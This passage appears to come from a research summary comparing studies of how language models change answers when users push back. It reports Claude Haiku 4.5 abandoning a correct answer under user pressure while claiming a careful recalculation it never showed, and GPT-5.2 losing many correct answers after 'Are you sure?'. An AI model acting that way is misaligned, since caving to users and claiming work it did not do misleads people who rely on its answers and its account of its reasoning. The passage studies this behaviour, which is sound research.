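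Claude Haiku 4.5 more often changed its answer without reworking the problem. In one problem, it had to say whether a number would be larger or smaller than 93.5 after 54 rounds of a calculation. The true value was 87. The model first calculated 93 and correctly answered "smaller". When the user expressed fairly strong confidence in "larger", it announced a careful recalculation but showed no working and gave a new value of 94. Under this kind of pressure, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. After "Are you sure?", wrong answers were the ones it abandoned more often, by 17.5 points.

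The controlled comparisons suggest two separate causes: the request implies that the answer was wrong, and the model defers to the user. Tran found that a challenge can make a model abandon a correct answer even when it offers no alternative. When the challenge does propose an answer, it influences which answer the model switches to. Uncertainty strengthens both effects but isn't necessary for either. Random variation and position explain less of the change, although none of these experiments isolated the effect of position.

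The studies disagree most about how much harm "Are you sure?" does by itself. In Saadat and Nemzer's experiment, GPT-5.2 lost 72 correct answers, more than half of its total, after being asked the question. In another study, the question changed less than an additional 3% of verdicts on average. The first study used difficult problems and had no neutral control, while the second used moral questions that the models mostly answered consistently. Repeating the first experiment with a neutral request would show how many of the 72 losses were due to the user's doubt.
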